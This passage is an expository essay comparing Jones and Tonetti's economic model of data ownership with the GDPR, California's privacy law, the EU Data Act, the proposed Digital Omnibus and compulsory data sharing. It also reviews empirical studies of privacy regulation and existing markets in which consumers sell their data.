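No major privacy law bans data sales as completely as the ban in Jones and Tonetti's model, and Tonetti has criticised the existing laws only mildly. He told the American Economic Association (2020) that the GDPR and California's privacy law were rightly trying to address very serious concerns. But he warned that a law under which firms own data and may not sell or share it protects privacy "in a really costly way", because it prevents broad use of the data. He wanted people to control their privacy and also be free to sell their data.

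Two years earlier he had told Stanford GSB that protecting privacy was important, "but that's not the whole picture", because many firms could use the same data in production. In their column, Jones and Tonetti hoped their research would inform "a market-based approach to regulation". These remarks date from 2018 to 2020, before the public dispute over training chatbots on personal data. Their joint presentation in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) was about automation and economic growth.

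### Where the GDPR stands

The GDPR does not make anyone the owner of personal data. It regulates "processing", which covers nearly everything a firm can do with information about an identifiable person, including storing it and passing it on. A firm needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Consent is the best known, and Galperti and Perego describe the law as requiring firms, among other things, to ask for consent before they collect data. But a firm often does not need consent. It may process data to carry out a contract with the person, obey another law, protect someone's life or perform a public task. It may also rely on its own "legitimate interests", or another firm's, unless the person's interests outweigh them.

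Firms can therefore sell personal data legally if both seller and buyer have a lawful basis. In the model's terms, this is firm ownership with conditions that hinder use by other firms much more than use by the firm that collected the data.

The most important condition is probably purpose limitation. A firm must say why it is collecting data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. A carmaker that records how its customers drive to maintain their cars cannot simply sell the records to a competitor for training software. Consent must be just as specific. People must know who wants their data and why, and they can withdraw consent at any time. Jones and Tonetti's data intermediary would struggle to comply with these rules because it resells its bundle to every firm, including firms that did not exist when the customer agreed.

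The GDPR allows more sharing in scientific research, where purpose limitation is looser, and it does not cover data that nobody can trace to a person. Jones and Tonetti remark in their 2020 slides that data can be useful even if it is anonymous. Software that reads medical scans, for example, does not need patients' names. But a hospital with anonymous scans is free to hoard them, so this exemption amounts to firm ownership. It also does little for genetic data and location histories, which are hard to make anonymous.

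Article 20 of the GDPR, the right to data portability, comes closest to consumer ownership. People can obtain the data they have provided to a firm, in machine-readable form, and take it to another firm. The first firm must send the data directly where technically feasible. It also keeps its copy, so both firms can use the same data, as nonrivalry allows.

The right to data portability has several limits. It covers only data that a person has provided, which regulators take to include a fitness tracker's heart-rate readings but not the conclusions that the firm draws from them. A firm does not have to comply if its legal basis for processing the data is legitimate interests rather than consent or a contract. People must apply to each firm separately, and nobody has to pay them for their data. The data may be of little use to a competitor, as Nicholas and Weinberg found with Facebook.

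People could still try to sell the data they obtain, but European regulators object to the idea. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, wrote in 2019 guidelines that personal data is not a tradeable commodity. Jones and Tonetti's slides quote the GDPR's statement that data protection is a fundamental right. They also quote its statement that this right must be considered in relation to its function in society, which suits their argument better.

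### What happened after the GDPR

Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz, in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), used records from a company that tracks visitors to online travel sites in many countries. They compared sites affected by the GDPR with unaffected sites, before and after May 2018. The company could observe about 12.5 percent fewer visitors on the affected sites. But it could follow the remaining visitors for longer, and advertisers valued them more highly, which made up for part of the loss. Aridor and colleagues suggest that some people had protected themselves by deleting cookies, which made one person look like several. Once these people could refuse tracking outright, the remaining records were more reliable.

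Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), examined more than 27,000 websites, many of which send visitors' data to outside companies for advertising and audience measurement. Shortly after the GDPR took effect, websites used about 15 percent fewer of these companies. The market for their services also became 17 percent more concentrated, as Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018.

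Mert Demirer and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. They found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent relative to similar American firms. This was equivalent to a 20 percent rise in the cost of data.

All three studies found that firms used or shared a tenth to a quarter less data, a much smaller drop than a ban would cause. Jones and Tonetti's formulas imply that the resulting output losses would be hard to detect. A 12.5 percent fall in broad use lowers output by less than 1 percent, and a firm with 26 percent less data of every kind produces about 2 percent less with the same labour.

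The studies also do not test the model's main prediction, that firms lose productivity when they cannot learn from each other's customers. Travel advertisers mostly use data to target the people it describes, and a firm's cloud storage may contain mainly its own data. The travel study does show that a privacy law can change the quality of the data that remains. Jones and Tonetti leave this out of their model, where all units of data are equally good.

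### California's opt-out

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, allows firms to sell a customer's data until the customer tells them to stop. Jones and Tonetti argue in their 2019 working paper that an opt-out law may have much the same effect as a ban on data sales. A consumer who allows the sale loses some privacy, while the firm keeps the money. Consumers benefit when firms use data to improve their products, but one person's data makes no noticeable difference. Even someone who cares only slightly about privacy therefore does best by opting out. If everyone opts out, firms can no longer use data from one another's customers.

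This argument holds only if opting out is effortless, but people have to find the right page for each firm, and many never do. The formulas give a rough estimate of the effect when only some people opt out, if firms still sell 13 percent of the data about people who don't, as under firm ownership, and nothing else changes. Consumption falls by about 4 percent if half of consumers opt out and by about 14 percent if nine tenths do, compared with 45 percent under a complete ban. An opt-out law is therefore nearly as harmful as a ban only if almost everyone opts out.

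California is making it easier to opt out of data sales. Firms there must already respect an opt-out signal that a person's browser can send to every site they visit, and a law passed in 2025 will require browsers to offer this setting from January 2027. The state's Delete Act also lets people send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, the companies that trade in personal data.

Jones and Tonetti's argument concerns an opt-out without payment, but California's law allows firms to pay customers who agree to the sale of their data. The firm is still the seller and decides whether to make an offer, so this is not consumer ownership. A carmaker that fears helping its competitors has no reason to pay its customers for permission to sell their data.

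### The EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers products that record data about their use, such as cars, household appliances and industrial machines. The user of a product can obtain this data or have the manufacturer pass it to another firm. For a car, this is much closer to consumer ownership than anything in the GDPR, because the Act covers technical as well as personal data and the manufacturer must supply the data continuously where feasible.

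| | Consumer ownership in the model | EU Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the data | Every firm, through a data intermediary | Firms the user chooses, except the largest platform companies |
| Who receives payment | The consumer | The manufacturer |
| What recipients may do with it | Anything, including compete with the manufacturer | What the user agrees to, except develop a competing product |
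| Exclusive deals | Impossible by assumption | A recipient may not stop a consumer from sharing the data with others |

Consumer ownership would probably need rules against exclusive deals, and the Act contains many of them. Besides the rule in the table, a manufacturer may give the data to another firm under these provisions only when the user asks, so it cannot choose a single favoured partner. Contract terms that take away the user's rights are not binding.

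In the model, consumers are paid for their data, but here the firm that receives the data pays the manufacturer. It pays a reasonable price, or only the cost of supplying the data if it is a small business or a non-profit research body. Users pay nothing and have no right to be paid, although they could try to negotiate a payment from the recipient. They are likely to share data when it gets them a cheaper repair or insurance policy, but they have much less reason to share it to help a firm train better software. An unpaid opt-out has the same problem.

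The Act would probably rule out Jones and Tonetti's example, in which Tesla's customers sell their driving data to Waymo. A recipient may not use the data to develop a product that competes with the one it came from, and a self-driving car competes with a Tesla. The Act also bars some platform companies from receiving data, including Waymo's owner, Alphabet. The ban on competing products preserves manufacturers' incentive to invest, but it also protects them from creative destruction, to which Jones and Tonetti's social planner gives no weight. The Act therefore helps repair shops and insurers more than it helps new carmakers.

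### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing several of these laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the part that delays deadlines in the EU's AI law took effect in July, but the changes to the GDPR and the Data Act are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only after that.

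The member states want a new GDPR article that would let firms use personal data to develop and run AI systems without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests. Many developers already rely on this basis, though its legality is disputed. People would keep a right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The campaign group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *KI* (2026). The phrase is a little misleading because the GDPR never gave people ownership of their data, but they would receive nothing for its use.

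In the model's terms, this change moves the GDPR towards firm ownership. Firms can more easily train AI on the data they hold, but they don't have to let anyone else use it. Consumers have a right to object, but this is another opt-out that doesn't pay them for allowing the use.

A different part of the Commission's proposal might have done more for broad use by narrowing the definition of personal data, so that firms could more easily use records in which codes replace people's names. A hospital could then have sent coded scans to software developers with fewer restrictions. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states instead kept the existing definition and added standards for coding data. They also rejected a central setting, such as one in the browser, that would have let people accept or refuse tracking on every site. Europe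 may therefore not get the kind of universal opt-out that California is introducing.

### Compulsory sharing

A government could also leave ownership unchanged and order firms to share their data. Jones and Tonetti list this as a question for further work in their March 2020 slides. One possible drawback they mention is that firms would have less incentive to collect data. They also ask whether compulsory sharing might suit particular cases, such as airline safety data after a crash.

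Mandatory sharing could weaken firms' incentive to collect data, but this is absent from Jones and Tonetti's model, where data costs nothing to collect. In the model, a government that ordered firms to share 56 percent of their data would match the planner's level of broad use. In reality, the incentive would depend on how firms get their data. Airlines must carry flight recorders, so having to share the recordings after a crash cannot discourage them from collecting the data. Waymo paid for artificial towns and test drives to collect its data, so it would have more reason to cut back.

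Two existing rules fit this distinction fairly well. Since 2021 the American road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems, and it publishes much of what they report. These reports are of limited use for training because they are summaries, without the full sensor recordings that driving software learns from. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give competing search engines access to anonymised data on what people search for and click on, which Google would collect anyway to run its search engine.

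The slides also cover a case in which China makes its firms share data and the United States does not. Under the baseline assumptions, raising broad use of data from 13 to 56 percent would increase output by about 10 percent. This would be a one-time gain, not a permanent increase in the growth rate, because firms in both countries would still trade some data.

### Would consumers sell their data?

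None of these laws creates a market in which consumers regularly sell data to many firms. In the 2018 Stanford GSB interview, Jones and Tonetti treated the design of such a marketplace as one of the next big questions. Jones said that people were working on it and that blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records without a central owner, might help. The model doesn't address this problem because it assumes that data intermediaries cost nothing to set up and make no profit. A real intermediary would have to check that data was genuine, track who could use it and make small payments to millions of people.

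Jones and Tonetti cite credit bureaus as a long-standing example of many firms using the same data. But lenders supply the records, and borrowers receive no payment. Credit bureaus are therefore better evidence that firms will sometimes pool data without consumer ownership when each needs the others' data.

People share data when they get something for it. Open banking in Britain, which lets customers give other firms access to their bank accounts, passed 10 million users in 2024. These customers receive a service, such as a budgeting app, rather than money. The firms mostly use each customer's data to serve that customer, so this is only a small step towards the broad use that Jones and Tonetti have in mind.

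An app called Neon paid people to record their phone calls and sold the recordings to AI companies. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that it had become the second most popular social networking app in Apple's American store. Neon went offline that same week, after TechCrunch found that users could access other people's recordings and transcripts. Evidently many people will sell quite sensitive data, but the buyer may not protect it, and a phone call also involves someone else.

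Anna Kazlauskas of Vana, a company that promotes user-owned data for AI, predicted in an interview with CoinDesk (2025) that over 100 million people would take part within a few years. She has an obvious interest in the forecast. Kazlauskas compares data on a platform to a car in a parking lot, which the owner can always take back. But data is nonrival, so the platform can keep a copy after the user takes the data elsewhere. Finding more buyers for data is much easier than taking it back from the first one.

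Companies have offered people far less for their data than the model implies. Under consumer ownership in the model's baseline, firms spend nearly 5 percent of GDP on data, which would be more than $4,000 a year for each person in the United States. Even at 1.5 percent of GDP, it would be more than $1,000. In 2014 Datacoup, a New York start-up, was offering people about $8 a month, or roughly $100 a year, for access to their card transactions and social media accounts. The model may overstate what data is worth, which would explain part of the gap. But prices would probably be low anyway while firms can get most of the data they want for free by making it a condition of using their services.
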